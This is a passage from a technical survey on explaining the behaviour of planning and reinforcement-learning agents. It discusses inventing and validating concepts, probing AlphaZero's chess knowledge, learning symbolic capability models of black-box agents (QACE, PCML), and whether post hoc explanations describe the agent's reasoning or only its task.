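| 2: at the second door with the key | Yes | Yes | Yes | Works |
| 3: at the second door after using the key on the first | Yes | Yes | No | Fails |

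"Left ledge empty" was false in the failure state and true whenever the door opened, so the search keeps it. The user is told that the door didn't open because the ledge was not empty. The confidence could also be high, because the formula doesn't account for a concept that happens to correlate with one the user left out.

The action fails in state 3 even though both listed concepts are true there, as they were each time the door opened. No list of preconditions made from these concepts can therefore be right, but the search does not detect this because it does not use states where the action fails. A program that also learns from failures, like Aineto and Scala's, would detect the problem. However, if the samples stop before the character uses the key, an empty ledge predicts success perfectly, and no check on those samples can expose the error.

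### Asking the user

The simplest remedy is to ask the user for more concepts. Sreedharan and colleagues expect some of the answers to be irrelevant, so they suggest that the software highlight the parts of the screen that matter most to the agent, as a hint, and ask for concepts related to them. It would then test whether a new concept explains the failure. They didn't try this, but the saliency maps they made of Sokoban-switch for another experiment always included the switch, so the hint would at least have pointed to the right place.

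A pair of states might be a better prompt. If moving left works in one state and fails in another, but the user's existing concepts describe both states identically, the software can show the user both screens and ask what is different. The user could still name an irrelevant difference, but the missing concept has to be among the differences.

A new concept also needs a classifier, and therefore labeled examples. *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (Soni, Thakur and colleagues, 2022) presents PRESCA, a system that makes these examples easier to find. Its purpose is to let users tell an agent what to avoid, not to explain the agent's behavior, but a missing concept causes the same difficulty in both cases.

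Their test environment is a two-dimensional version of Minecraft on a 7 × 7 grid, where the agent has to bring a ladder to a target. It can make a ladder from planks, or it can enter a storage area, pick up a broken ladder and repair it. The user wants the agent to stay out of the storage area, but the system has no concept for that. It does have a classifier for "has broken ladder". PRESCA learns "in storage area" like this:

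1. The user states how the new concept leads to a known one. Here, the agent has to be in the storage area to get the broken ladder.

2. The agent acts at random until "has broken ladder" changes from false to true. It must have been in the storage area just before, so the software saves the earlier state as a positive example. It collects 40 of these.

3. The agent takes short random walks from these states, and the user labels the states along the way. Many of them are positive too, because leaving the storage area usually takes several moves. The software continues until it has 100 positive examples.

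4. The user labels randomly chosen states until there are 200 negative examples. This is quick because the concept is rare.

5. The software trains a convolutional network on the labels and adds the concept to a shared vocabulary for future users.

The agent then learns its task again, with a penalty whenever the classifier detects the storage area.

Sometimes the user can only connect the new concept to a known one through several others. For example, "broken ladder" connects to "has ladder", which connects to "ladder at the target". If only the last concept is in the system's vocabulary, the system has to work backward and learn rough classifiers for the concepts in between. To reduce labeling, the user draws a box around the part of the image that shows the concept, in 15 images per concept. The system then finds and labels other images with similar patches. If the resulting classifier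 isn't good enough at finding examples, the system goes back to using labels from the user.

| Concept the system already knew | Links to "in storage area" | Labels with PRESCA | Boxes drawn | Labels without the box method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has broken ladder | 1 | 303 | 0 | Not applicable |
| Has ladder | 2 | 381 | 15 | 527 |
| Ladder at the target | 3 | 382 | 30 | 689 |

The box method saved 146 labels with two links and 307 with three. In all three cases, the agent reached its goal on all ten maps without entering the storage area, while an agent trained on the original rewards entered it every time.

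Soni and colleagues didn't compare PRESCA with labeling random states, the method the causal link is meant to improve on. The savings over random labeling could be much larger. If the agent is in the storage area in 5 percent of states, finding 100 positive examples at random would take about 2,000 labels. The user in the experiment was a program that answered every question correctly, so the experiment doesn't show how people would cope with 300 questions.

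For explanations, the causal link itself can be a problem because the user may not know it. A user who asks why an attempt to get the broken ladder failed elsewhere doesn't know that the agent has to be in the storage area to get it. PRESCA is more useful if the new concept is also part of a rule the user already knows. For example, a player may know that the character loses a life when it touches the skull. States just before the character loses a life are then likely examples of "next to the skull", and the player only has to separate out the ones where the character fell.

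### Symbols without names

Software can also invent the missing symbols, as early systems did for planning. *From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2018) derives symbols from an agent's skills, so that a symbol stands for a set of states in which a skill can start or end. *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai and Fukunaga, 2018) trains a neural network to compress pictures of a puzzle into a string of bits and then plans with the bits. *Learning First-Order Symbolic Representations for Planning from the Structure of the State Space* (Bonet and Geffner, 2020) starts from a graph that shows only which actions connect which states, and looks for the simplest planning model that produces the same graph.

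These symbols only have to make planning work, so a bit may be on in states that seem to a person to have nothing in common. An explanation like "the action failed because bit 17 was off" would be no better than quoting the console's memory.

People can understand a symbol without a meaningful name if they can understand its definition. Crespo-Fernández, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning and Refinement of Causal Models through Dynamic Predicate Invention*, tested a program that learns rules for crossing a grid with lava. The program names the concepts it invents p1, p2 and so on, but defines them using facts and relations that people have supplied, such as which cells are adjacent. One of them, p5, means "moving into lava". The agent reached its goal on its second attempt, after dying once, while a standard reinforcement learning agent needed 129 attempts. By then the program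 had 43 rules, including 28 for invented concepts, so a user would have to read many definitions. The researchers interpreted the symbols themselves and didn't test whether other people could.

### Symbols with names

Foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data, can propose concepts that already have names. Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues (2025), in *SkillWrapper*, use GPT-5 this way for robots with built-in skills such as picking up, stacking and pouring. The robot can run each skill but has no description of when it works. SkillWrapper starts without any concepts and adds one when its current vocabulary can't account for what happened:

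1. GPT-5 suggests a sequence of skills, and the robot tries it and records images before and after each skill.

2. The software looks for two attempts at the same skill, one successful and one failed, where the preconditions it has learned so far were true both times. It also looks for a successful and a failed attempt that appear to have had the same effect.

3. It shows GPT-5 both attempts and asks for a concept that distinguishes them.

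4. It adds the concept on a trial basis, relearns the skills' preconditions and effects, and checks how well they fit all the recorded attempts. It keeps the concept only if the score is high enough.

5. GPT-5 then acts as the classifier and judges from images whether the concept holds.

The check in the second step would have caught the mistake about the empty ledge, because it compares failures with successes.

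Yang and colleagues measured how many planning problems the learned models could solve, and how often the planner correctly found no plan for an impossible task. They compared SkillWrapper with expert-written models. In the simulated kitchen, they also tested the simulator's own eight concepts, with perfect readings instead of GPT-5's judgments.

| | SkillWrapper | Expert | Simulator's concepts |
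|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, up to 7 steps | 73% | 80% | 80% |
| Kitchen, up to 15 steps | 38% | 57% | 17% |
| Kitchen, impossible tasks | 100% | 100% | 43% |
| Robot arm, familiar scenes | 77% | 67% | – |
| Robot arm, new scene | 60% | 53% | – |
| Robot arm, impossible tasks | 67% | 47% | – |

Each robot arm result comes from only five problems, tested three times, so the lead over the expert there is weak evidence. The result for the simulator's concepts is more informative because it shows that a vocabulary can distinguish all states and still be too poor to express simple preconditions. These concepts describe every possible kitchen state unambiguously, but none of them stands for having nothing on top of an object, so the learned model couldn't express that the robot has to unstack things before picking up what is underneath.

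Inventing too many concepts also causes trouble. In one of the kitchen runs that went badly, one extra concept, "on cutting board", split the recorded attempts into groups too small to rule out coincidences. One learned description of cutting has nine preconditions, not counting those that only require objects to be different, while the expert's has four. An explanation might use one of the extra preconditions.

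### Whether a name means what it seems to mean

SkillWrapper's names for concepts are easy to read, but GPT-5 doesn't always apply them as a person would. On the robot arm, it judged four of the six concepts correctly every time, including "mug full" and "plate is dirty", but it was right only 60 percent of the time for "holding" and "gripper empty", perhaps the plainest of the six. Yang and colleagues traced the errors to a sponge, possibly because its color was too close to the background's. These two concepts caused all the planning failures in that experiment.

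The definition can also differ from what the name suggests. SkillWrapper's "cut into pieces" requires at least two visible pieces that don't touch each other, so a head of lettuce sliced but not pulled apart would not count. If a recipe step failed for that reason, the user would hear that the lettuce wasn't cut, even though they could see that it was.

In *GRAIL*, agents adjust a language model's definitions during play, so the meaning of a term can change while its name and the rules that use it stay fixed. Each definition is a function that turns the distance between two objects into a value from 0 to 1, and a small neural network learns a version of it. The network is trained to earn a high score while staying close to the original function at 49 × 49 test points, but the requirement to stay close can weaken as training goes on.

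In a simplified version of *Kangaroo* without enemies, agents that used Claude's functions unchanged scored 910 points on average. GRAIL agents that started from the same functions scored 3,625, close to the 3,683 scored by agents with expert-written definitions. The agents did better as their definitions moved away from Claude's. Some of the changes improved the definitions, such as a new "left of ladder" that took the platforms into account. But some agents learned a "left of ladder" that responded to a ladder on a different platform, and an "on ladder" that favored the top platform, probably because reaching the top earned the largest reward. These errors mostly appeared when training only weakly favored the original definition.

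A good score therefore doesn't show that a concept has kept its meaning. In the full version of *Kangaroo*, GRAIL with Claude's functions had the highest average score, 8,155, but reached the top only 0.79 times per game, compared with 3.48 for the expert definitions.

A readable name may not mean what a user expects, but the user can check. The software could show 30 varied states and compare the user's labels with the classifier's. If they agree on all 30, the rate of disagreement in such states is probably below 10 percent, because a higher rate would produce a perfect match less than 5 percent of the time. With a classifier as poor as the one for "holding", about 12 of the 30 labels would differ.

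### Teaching the person

People may have no word for what the agent has learned. Researchers have studied this in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, first looked for concepts that people already have. They used 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops, and the components of the evaluation function in Stockfish 8, an older chess program. For each concept, they trained linear models to predict its value from AlphaZero's activations on up to 100,000 positions from human games. They repeated this for every layer and for many stages of training.

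Many of the concepts could be recovered at least in part from AlphaZero's network. Accuracy often stayed low for the first 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly. It typically increased through the first ten of the network's 20 main layers and then leveled off. Recovering a concept from the network doesn't show that AlphaZero uses it to choose moves.

Other results suggested a mismatch. Stockfish's measure of threats became harder to recover as AlphaZero grew stronger. McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where predictions of Stockfish's overall score from AlphaZero's activations had the largest errors. In 12 of them, the prediction was more favorable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12, White could capture Black's queen. AlphaZero's network may already take the capture into account, while Stockfish's function scores the board as it stands. *Exploring Human-AI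 Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found a larger gap in a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts with up to 85 percent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent in deeper layers.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went on to look for concepts that people don't have. Before each move, AlphaZero explores possible continuations. The researchers compared the activations along the best continuation, *z*⁺, with those along worse ones, *z*⁻, and looked for a direction *v* that separates them at every depth *t*:

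minimize ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ

Minimizing ‖*v*‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in *v*, favors directions that involve few neurons. In practice the condition needs a margin, because otherwise a vector of zeros would satisfy it. A direction found this way represents something AlphaZero's preferred plan has more of. Plans that avoid something require the reverse inequality.

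The researchers then filtered the concepts for teachability and novelty. To test teachability, they trained another AI system on positions that illustrate a concept and checked whether that system got better at such positions. To test novelty, they compared activations from AlphaZero's games with activations from grandmasters' games, and kept concepts that depend on patterns found only in AlphaZero's games.

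In one of the resulting positions, Black's king is exposed and White's queen and rooks are ready to attack. Most players would capture a pawn or piece on h5 with the rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board. This plan is slow, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as maneuvering pieces across the whole board, and say that such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them. They therefore taught the concepts through examples instead of definitions.

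Schut and colleagues taught the concepts to four of the world's best chess players. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an article on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in such positions and took another test. Schut and colleagues, who call the study preliminary, report that all four chose AlphaZero's moves more often on the second test.

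If each player had been equally likely to get better or worse, all four would have improved by chance one time in 16. A before-and-after comparison also can't easily separate learning a particular concept from getting used to AlphaZero's style. The researchers chose these players because they are exceptionally good at spotting a pattern in a few chess positions. An ordinary user who asks about a single decision might need far more examples, or might never see what they have in common.

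## Learning a symbolic description of everything an agent can do

Someone deciding whether to rely on an agent may not have a particular decision to ask about. *Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019) gives the example of a person who wants a robot to deliver groceries but doubts that it can do the job. The person could ask a human courier whether an ordinary bag is all right for refrigerated food. A local explanation doesn't help here, because there is no plan or foil to explain yet. Srivastava's group at Arizona State University has therefore developed programs that learn a symbolic model of the whole agent, which people can consult before using the agent.

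### Interrogating an agent

The group's first program of this kind, the agent interrogation algorithm, needs a list of the agent's actions, a simulator and the user's vocabulary with exact definitions. The vocabulary consists of predicates, which are concepts with blanks for objects, such as "package *p* is at location *l*". The program gives the agent a starting state and a short plan to run in the simulator, then records how many steps worked and what was true at the end. The agent itself doesn't need the vocabulary.

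An action's precondition can require a fact to be true, require it to be false, or not mention it. The action's effect can make the fact true, make it false, or leave it unchanged. Of these nine combinations, the program excludes the two redundant ones, where the effect gives the fact the value the precondition already requires. That leaves seven combinations for each pair of action and fact, so two actions and five facts allow 7¹⁰ possible models, or about 282 million.

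The program fills in a model one slot at a time instead of comparing complete models. A slot is one fact in the precondition or effect of one action. The program starts with an empty model, creates the three versions of the first slot, and looks for a test on which two of them give different results. Dropping one version also rules out every complete model that contains it, which is up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 models if ten other slots are still open.

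Suppose the action is loading a package into a truck at location L1, and the slot is "the package is at L1" in the precondition. The program already knows that the truck has to be there. The three versions make these predictions:

| Starting state | Package must be at L1 | Package must not be at L1 | Doesn't matter | Agent's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck and package at L1 | Works | Fails | Works | Works |
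| Truck at L1, package at L2 | Fails | Works | Works | Fails |

The result in the first state eliminates "must not be at L1". The remaining two versions predict different results in the second state, where loading fails. The two states differ only in where the package is, so its location must be the reason, and "must be at L1" is correct. Without the first state for comparison, the failure might have been due to a requirement the program hasn't considered yet, such as an open truck door. The first state also shows the effect of loading, since the package ends up in the truck and is no longer at L1.

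Verma and colleagues' written rule for handling failures differs from this comparison and seems to contain a mistake. If adding the missing fact to the failing state makes the action work, the rule treats that fact as irrelevant, which would be wrong for the truck. The program learned correct models in the experiments, so the software presumably doesn't follow the rule as written.

Finding a test is a planning problem. The program merges two candidate models into one that allows an action if either candidate does. The goal is to reach a point where only one candidate allows the next action, or where the two predict different states. An ordinary planner can solve this, and the longest plans in the experiments had three steps.

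Verma and colleagues tested the program on ten hidden models from the planning competition and on two simulators that show their states as pictures. It learned the correct model every time. The table shows six of the twelve cases. The number of slots is twice the number of facts times the number of actions.

| Agent's task | Facts | Actions | Slots | Tests used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 5 | 3 | 30 | 17 |
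| Logistics | 18 | 6 | 216 | 68 |
| Barman | 83 | 17 | 2,822 | 357 |
| Freecell | 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 535 |
| Sokoban, from pictures | 35 | 3 | 210 | 201 |
| Doors, from pictures | 10 | 2 | 40 | 252 |

In Doors, the program needed more than six tests per slot, although the paper states that it never needed as many tests as there are slots. Generating a test took 5 to 25 milliseconds on average in most of the competition tasks and 2.2 seconds in Freecell. FAMA, which learns from records of plans, sometimes got close to the correct model sooner, but its accuracy kept rising and falling, so it was hard to know when to stop.

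Verma and colleagues prove that the interrogation always ends and that every model it returns behaves exactly like the agent's. The proof assumes that actions have fixed results, that preconditions are plain lists, and that the user's predicates can express the agent's model. A precondition such as "not next to the skull or has a sword" would violate the second assumption.

The program also relies on every state being read correctly, because one misread state can permanently eliminate the right candidate, as in the simplest version of the precondition search. The researchers wrote the picture classifiers for Sokoban and Doors themselves and left noisy detection to future work.

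### From actions to capabilities

*Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) distinguishes an agent's actions from its capabilities, which are what it can bring about through its own planning or policy. A complete list of actions doesn't show what an agent can achieve. For example, a beginner and an expert at *Montezuma's Revenge* have the same 18 joystick inputs, but only the expert can reach the key. A software update can also change an agent's capabilities without changing its actions.

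Their example is a game modeled on *The Legend of Zelda*. The hero, Link, has to defeat a monster called Ganon, pick up a key and leave through a door. The agent's actions are keystrokes, and pressing E can either pick up the key or defeat Ganon, depending on where Link is standing and which way he is facing. The program finds the capabilities like this:

1. It gives the agent random tasks and records the states the agent passes through.

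2. It translates each state into the user's predicates and removes repetitions. If Link turns on the spot, nothing changes in the translation, because the vocabulary has no predicate for direction.

3. It treats every remaining change as a candidate capability. If Ganon is alive in one state and defeated in the next, the candidate's effects include "Ganon is not alive".

4. It replaces specific objects with blanks and merges candidates that then match. Defeating Ganon in cell 5 from cell 6 and defeating him in another cell become the same capability, with blanks for the player, the monster and the two cells.

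5. It completes the preconditions and effects with further tests, because the recordings may leave some of them open.

The tests in the last step come from the interrogation algorithm, but the agent has no command called "defeat the monster". The program therefore turns each test into waypoints, which are states the agent must reach in order by its own methods. It uses the predicate definitions to fill in each waypoint at the level of detail the agent works with.

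For example, the program may need to determine whether this capability requires the monster to be alive or already defeated. It puts Link next to a living Ganon and sets the same state without Ganon as the waypoint. The agent reaches it, which rules out "already defeated". In the finished description, a player next to a living monster can reach a state where the monster is defeated and its cell is empty.

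Verma and colleagues prove that the learned capabilities fit all the recordings, that each one is realizable, and that the program finds every capability if given unlimited random recordings. The proofs require a deterministic, fully observable task and predicates that can express the capabilities. They also require local connectivity, meaning that if two detailed states look the same in the user's vocabulary, some sequence of actions leads from one to the other. States that differ only in which way Link faces meet this requirement, because he can turn around. The requirement could fail if he had a single arrow that the vocabulary didn't mention. The states before and after he shot it into a wall could look the same, but no keystroke would bring the arrow back.

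The guarantee is weaker than the word "capability" suggests. A capability counts as realizable if some sequence of keystrokes produces its effects, whether or not this agent would choose that sequence. For example, defeating Ganon would count as realizable from a position where the right keystrokes would succeed, even though an agent with a poor policy could fail from there.

The experiments used four games and two types of agent, neither of which had learned to play. One type followed hand-written policies, and the other searched for routes with the standard A* algorithm. An exhaustive search can find a route to any reachable state, so the search agents' capabilities are properties of the game. The policy agents are a better test of the distinction between what an agent can do and what the game allows. They needed more tests than the search agents in almost all cases, because many waypoints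 lay off their policies' routes and those tests failed. The number of tests grew with the size of the grid in every game. In a user study, people predicted the agent's behavior more accurately from the capability descriptions than from descriptions of keystrokes.

### Commands with several possible outcomes

The same command to a robot can have different results. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) gives the example of a café robot that can pick up an item only if its arm is empty, its battery is charged, and it is in the same place as the item. When the robot is given the command under these conditions, it picks up the item with probability 0.7, runs out of charge with probability 0.2, and changes nothing with probability 0.1.

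Their program, QACE, is given the names of the robot's commands, called capabilities, so it doesn't have to discover them. It first learns which outcomes are possible, using the same three versions of each slot, and works out the probabilities at the end. QACE tests the robot with small policies rather than fixed plans, because the right next step depends on what has happened so far. One such policy is "if there is an item on the table and the arm is empty, pick it up; if the robot is holding an item and isn't at the dishwasher, go there". In the experiments, the robot ran each policy five times. The estimated probability of an outcome is the number of times it occurred divided by the number of times the robot carried out the command.

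Verma and colleagues prove that if the program has all the predicates needed to describe the robot, the list of preconditions and possible outcomes is sound (every transition it allows can happen) and complete (it allows every transition that can happen). The probabilities are guaranteed to be right only in the limit of infinitely many runs, and only if the outcomes are identifiable, meaning that in at least one state they all leave visibly different results. If the robot sometimes drops an item back where it was and sometimes never moves its arm, the two outcomes look the same when described with these predicates.

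In practice, completeness also depends on how often the robot runs each command. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings (Extended Version)* (2023) gives the minimum number of executions per command as twice the number of predicates times the number of runs per test. For the café robot's five predicates, that is 50 executions. An outcome with a 1 percent probability has a 61 percent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of never occurring in 50 executions, and the model would then omit it. The standard error of the estimated probability of a successful pickup would be about 6 percentage points.

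The researchers tested QACE on the café robot and four other simulated agents: a warehouse robot, a driving agent, a first responder robot and an elevator controller. They measured accuracy by variational distance, the average difference between the true and the learned probabilities over a set of test transitions *D*:

δ = (1/|*D*|) Σ |*P*_true(*s*′ | *s*, *c*) − *P*_learned(*s*′ | *s*, *c*)|

Here *c* is the command, *s* the state before it and *s*′ the state after it. The distance was close to zero for all five agents, although the test problems had more objects than the one training problem. To reach GLIB-G's best accuracy, QACE needed at most 4 percent as many samples as GLIB-G, a program that explores by setting distant goals.

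GLIB learned slightly faster for the warehouse robot. The paper attributes this to the robot having only two capabilities, one of them deterministic, but the extended version lists four for that robot. The paper's description fits the driving agent, which can move, which risks a flat tire, and change a tire, which always works.

### Designing tests for agents built on language models

Verma, Karia and others also worked on discovering capabilities when outcomes are uncertain, in *Learning AI-System Capabilities under Stochasticity* (2023). Bramblett, Karia and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities*, present a method that combines discovery with probabilities and doesn't limit preconditions to plain lists. They define a capability by its intent, the condition the agent is trying to bring about. For a cleaning robot, the intent might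 be "location 1 is clean". In their example, the robot has the vacuum cleaner and is either charged or at the charger. Trying to clean the location then has three possible outcomes:

| Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | The location is clean and the battery is empty |
| 0.25 | The location is clean and the robot is at the charger |
| 0.25 | The battery is empty and the location is still dirty |

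The program, PCML, treats each fact that changes during a random walk in the simulator as a possible intent. It then has the agent try to achieve these intents from different states, and groups the states by the set of outcomes observed in them. It builds two models from these groups. The pessimistic model applies a group's outcomes only to states already in that group, while the optimistic model applies them to every state not yet observed in another group. If the robot has never tried to clean with an empty battery, the two models will usually predict different outcomes, so trying it would be an informative test.

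The agent may need to use several capabilities to reach such a state. PCML looks for a good sequence with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible sequences and spends more time on the promising ones. At each state *s*, it picks the capability *c* with the highest value of

*Q*(*s*, *c*) + κ √(ln *N*(*s*) / *N*(*s*, *c*))

*Q* estimates how strongly the two models will disagree after this choice. *N*(*s*) is the number of visits to the state, and *N*(*s*, *c*) is the number of times the search chose this capability there. The second term favors choices the search has rarely tried, and the constant κ sets how strongly. One version, PCML-E, tracks each model's full probability distribution over states and measures disagreement by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The other, PCML-S, follows sampled states and rewards reaching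 a state that is possible under only one of the models. The agent executes each chosen test 25 times.

Bramblett and colleagues tested agents much closer to current AI systems than those in the earlier papers. One used GPT-4.1-mini to move through MiniGrid, a small grid world with locked doors and lava. Another, a simulated robot arm, used Llama 3.1 8B to stack blocks. It was based on SayCan, a system that lets a language model choose a robot's skills. Others included a reinforcement learning agent in the cooking game *Overcooked* and a conventional planner.

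The learned models reveal weaknesses that a list of actions would not:

- The MiniGrid agent reached the northwest part of the grid in 10 percent of attempts, and on the way it picked up a key and opened a door that it didn't need.
- It got the blue key in the southwest 80 percent of the time when it started in the northwest, but failed when it started near the key.
- The robot arm put the green block on the yellow one about 6 percent of the time. In 40 percent of attempts it picked up the whole tower instead.

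The second result shows most clearly how an action differs from a capability. Picking up the key is easier from nearby, so a model of the game's actions would suggest that the agent can pick it up from there.

These models generalize less over objects and places than the ones for the Zelda-like game. Bramblett and colleagues tried replacing specific places with blanks, but this made the models inaccurate, because the MiniGrid agent could get the key from some quadrants and not from others with the same connections. The vocabulary also records only the quadrant, not the exact cell, so a success rate of 80 percent is an average over the cells where the tests happened to start and may not hold for each of them.

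The researchers compared PCML with random exploration, using a sampled version of variational distance. PCML-S's distance was about 60 percent lower than random exploration's in MiniGrid and 20 percent lower for the robot arm, and PCML-E's was 60 percent lower in *Overcooked*. In a blocks task, random exploration needed 19 times as many executions to match PCML. They limited most learning runs to two days, MiniGrid runs to 12 hours and *Overcooked* runs to three hours, but a run could end earlier if 20 tests in a row found nothing new. They did not compare PCML with QACE or GLIB. Before measuring accuracy, they removed the rules under which the agent fails to achieve its intent, so the figures are weak evidence of how well PCML predicts complete failures, which are important for safety.

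PCML's guarantees assume that the predicates can express the agent's true capability model. Under one theorem, the optimistic and pessimistic models are both correct if they agree and the agent has shown every possible outcome of every capability in every state, which is a demanding condition. Another theorem requires only that the models agree, but its proof assumes that the data already contain every possible transition. If some transitions are missing, the two models can agree and both be wrong. For example, an outcome with a probability of 1 percent has a 78 percent chance of not occurring in 25 runs, and neither model includes outcomes that have never occurred. The paper also describes the optimistic model as sound with respect to the data, but the proof shows only that it is complete. Like QACE, PCML converges to the true probabilities only with unlimited samples.

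### Choosing between a local model and a whole-agent model

The test counts are hard to compare directly. Sreedharan and colleagues' local method sampled up to 500 states to find one missing precondition and up to 750 to establish a cost bound. The interrogation algorithm learned every precondition and effect in its version of Sokoban with 201 tests, each a plan of up to three steps. It needs fewer tests mainly because it chooses them deliberately and assumes every result is correct, not because learning a whole model is easier.

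The work of building a whole-agent model grows with the number of actions. For one screen of *Montezuma's Revenge*, with 10 concepts and 18 joystick inputs, the interrogation algorithm would have 2 × 10 × 18 = 360 slots to fill. To explain why walking left fails, the local search starts with 10 candidates for a single action. The whole model is worth the extra effort if people will ask many different questions, or if they want to know the agent's limits before using it.

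| | Local model | Model of all actions | Model of capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | One foil that fails or costs more | Every action the agent has | What the agent achieved in recordings and tests |
| Concepts | Learned classifiers that can make mistakes | Exact definitions | Exact definitions |
| Costs | Lower bounds | Not included | Not included |
| After the agent learns a new policy | Still valid if the task is the same | Still valid if the task is the same | Needs new tests |

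The whole-agent methods need more from the vocabulary. They all assume the predicates are already defined, and none has an equivalent of the explanatory confidence that allows for classifier errors. Learned classifiers would cause an extra problem for capability discovery, which has to construct a detailed state from a list of predicates. A classifier can detect whether the skull is on the left in a given state of the console's memory, but it can't identify which bytes to change to put it there.

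All the methods need a simulator or something similar, but they use it differently. The local method samples the agent's own model at states near the plan or the foil. PCML has to be able to reset the simulator and return to states it has already visited, which is less demanding than constructing new states. Verma and colleagues suggest that QACE could test an agent in the real world where safety isn't a concern, but they don't say how to tell when that would be safe. Someone who has bought a household robot may have no simulator at all, and running every test five times could damage things in the home.

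Retraining affects the models differently because they describe different things. If the agent learns a better policy for *Montezuma's Revenge*, the skull is still deadly, so a precondition learned from the game's simulator stays correct, as does a model of all the game's actions. If the agent plans with a learned model of the game and retraining changes that model, the precondition and the action model may both need new tests. A capability model can become outdated in either case because it depends on how the agent uses its actions. An agent that used to fail when it started near the key might now succeed, or vice versa.

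After an agent is updated, the interrogation algorithm can start again from scratch. In *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents*, Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava avoid some of this work by starting from the old model and a few observations of the updated agent. Their program uses the observations to decide what to test, then revises the old model. This helps most when an update changes only a few of the agent's abilities, because the old model is then still mostly correct.

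## Whether the explanation describes the agent or only its task

A precondition learned from a game's simulator is a rule of the game, so it may reveal little about the agent. "Moving left requires that the skull is not on the left" holds for every player of *Montezuma's Revenge*, including one whose choices don't depend on the skull.

### Preference accounts and process accounts

A preference account explains why one plan is better than another according to a model, while a process account explains how the agent reached its decision. Sreedharan and Kambhampati take this distinction from Pat Langley's "Varieties of Explainable Agency", a 2019 workshop paper at the planning conference ICAPS. They consider post hoc symbolic explanations well suited to preference accounts, because one can compare two plans in a symbolic model without knowing how the agent found either.

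Suppose two trained agents both jump over the skull. One jumps whenever the skull is directly to its left. The other jumps at a particular spot on the platform, because jumping there led to the key during training. In this invented example, the skull normally waits at that spot, so the two agents behave identically until someone changes the game:

| Situation | Walking left into that spot | Agent that reacts to the skull | Agent that reacts to its position |
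|---|---|---|---|
| Skull in its usual place | Fails | Jumps | Jumps |
| Skull removed | Works | Walks | Jumps |
| Skull moved further left | Works | Walks, then jumps at the skull | Jumps, then walks into the skull |

The precondition search would give the same explanation for both agents. That explanation would be correct as a preference account, but wrong as a process account for the agent that reacts to its position. A user who believed it might expect that agent to avoid skulls on other screens.

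Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the agent reasons soundly over its own model, and so never picks a plan that its model predicts will fail or cost more than a known alternative. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee this. They acknowledge that an agent may not conform to its internal model, and that an explanation could then lead people to trust the agent more than they should.

Even a sound agent may never have considered the foil. A planning program could find the route with the jump, prove that it is optimal, and stop without simulating a walk left into the skull. Walking left would indeed fail, but the program would not have rejected it for that reason.

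Sreedharan and Kambhampati suggest testing the link by changing the concept in the current state and checking whether the agent picks a different action. Removing the skull, for example, separates the two agents in the table. But the test can miss a real influence. An agent that jumps if it detects either the skull or the usual spot would still jump after the skull was removed, even though it responds to skulls elsewhere. The edited state may also be unlike anything the agent met in training.

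A less demanding check is to count how often the agent breaks the rule. If the agent meets the skull in 300 varied situations and never walks into it, it probably breaks the rule in less than 1 percent of such situations. This would justify some trust in the agent's behavior without showing what causes it.

### Where the test plans came from

None of the seven explanations in Sreedharan and colleagues' experiments was for a decision they attribute to a trained agent. The researchers produced the foils for both games, and the agent's plans for Sokoban, by playing the games. They took their samples from random walks in the games, so the game itself served as the "agent's model".

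The researchers did train one agent, a deep Q-network (a neural network that estimates Q-values), but they used it only to make saliency maps for a comparison with their own explanations. It played the version of Sokoban-switch where pushing a box with the switch off ends the game with a penalty of 100. They added a small penalty for not turning on the switch, so the agent had two incentives to step on it, since boxes don't move otherwise and ignoring the switch loses points in itself. If the small penalty alone was enough to teach the habit, "pushing requires the switch to be on" would still be a true rule of the game, but it would not be the source of the agent's behavior. Training a second agent without the small penalty would help to show whether this was the case.

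If an agent's model is learned, a faithful explanation of that model could also be false about the game. For example, the neural network an agent plans with might wrongly predict that the character can walk through the skull from the right, and a faithful explanation would include that error. This could not happen in the experiments, because the agent's model was the game itself.

Sreedharan and colleagues reply that soundness doesn't matter if the explanation is only meant as a preference account. They have in mind a person and an agent working together on a better solution. Someone who wants to get through the first screen needs to know about the skull, but not how the agent found its route. This is a good answer as long as the explanation is worded as a preference account. "Walking left would fail because the skull is on the left" meets that condition, but "The agent jumped because the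 skull was on the left" also makes a claim about why the agent acted, which the precondition search doesn't test.

In *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, Langley (2019) sets a stricter standard. He argues that an explanation must give genuine insight into why the agent acted, and that a plausible rationalization after the fact isn't enough, even when the agent's own procedures can't be interpreted. By this standard, opaque policies learned from large training sets don't qualify. He wants agents to record the alternatives they consider and their reasons for choosing among them, so that they can retrieve these records when asked.

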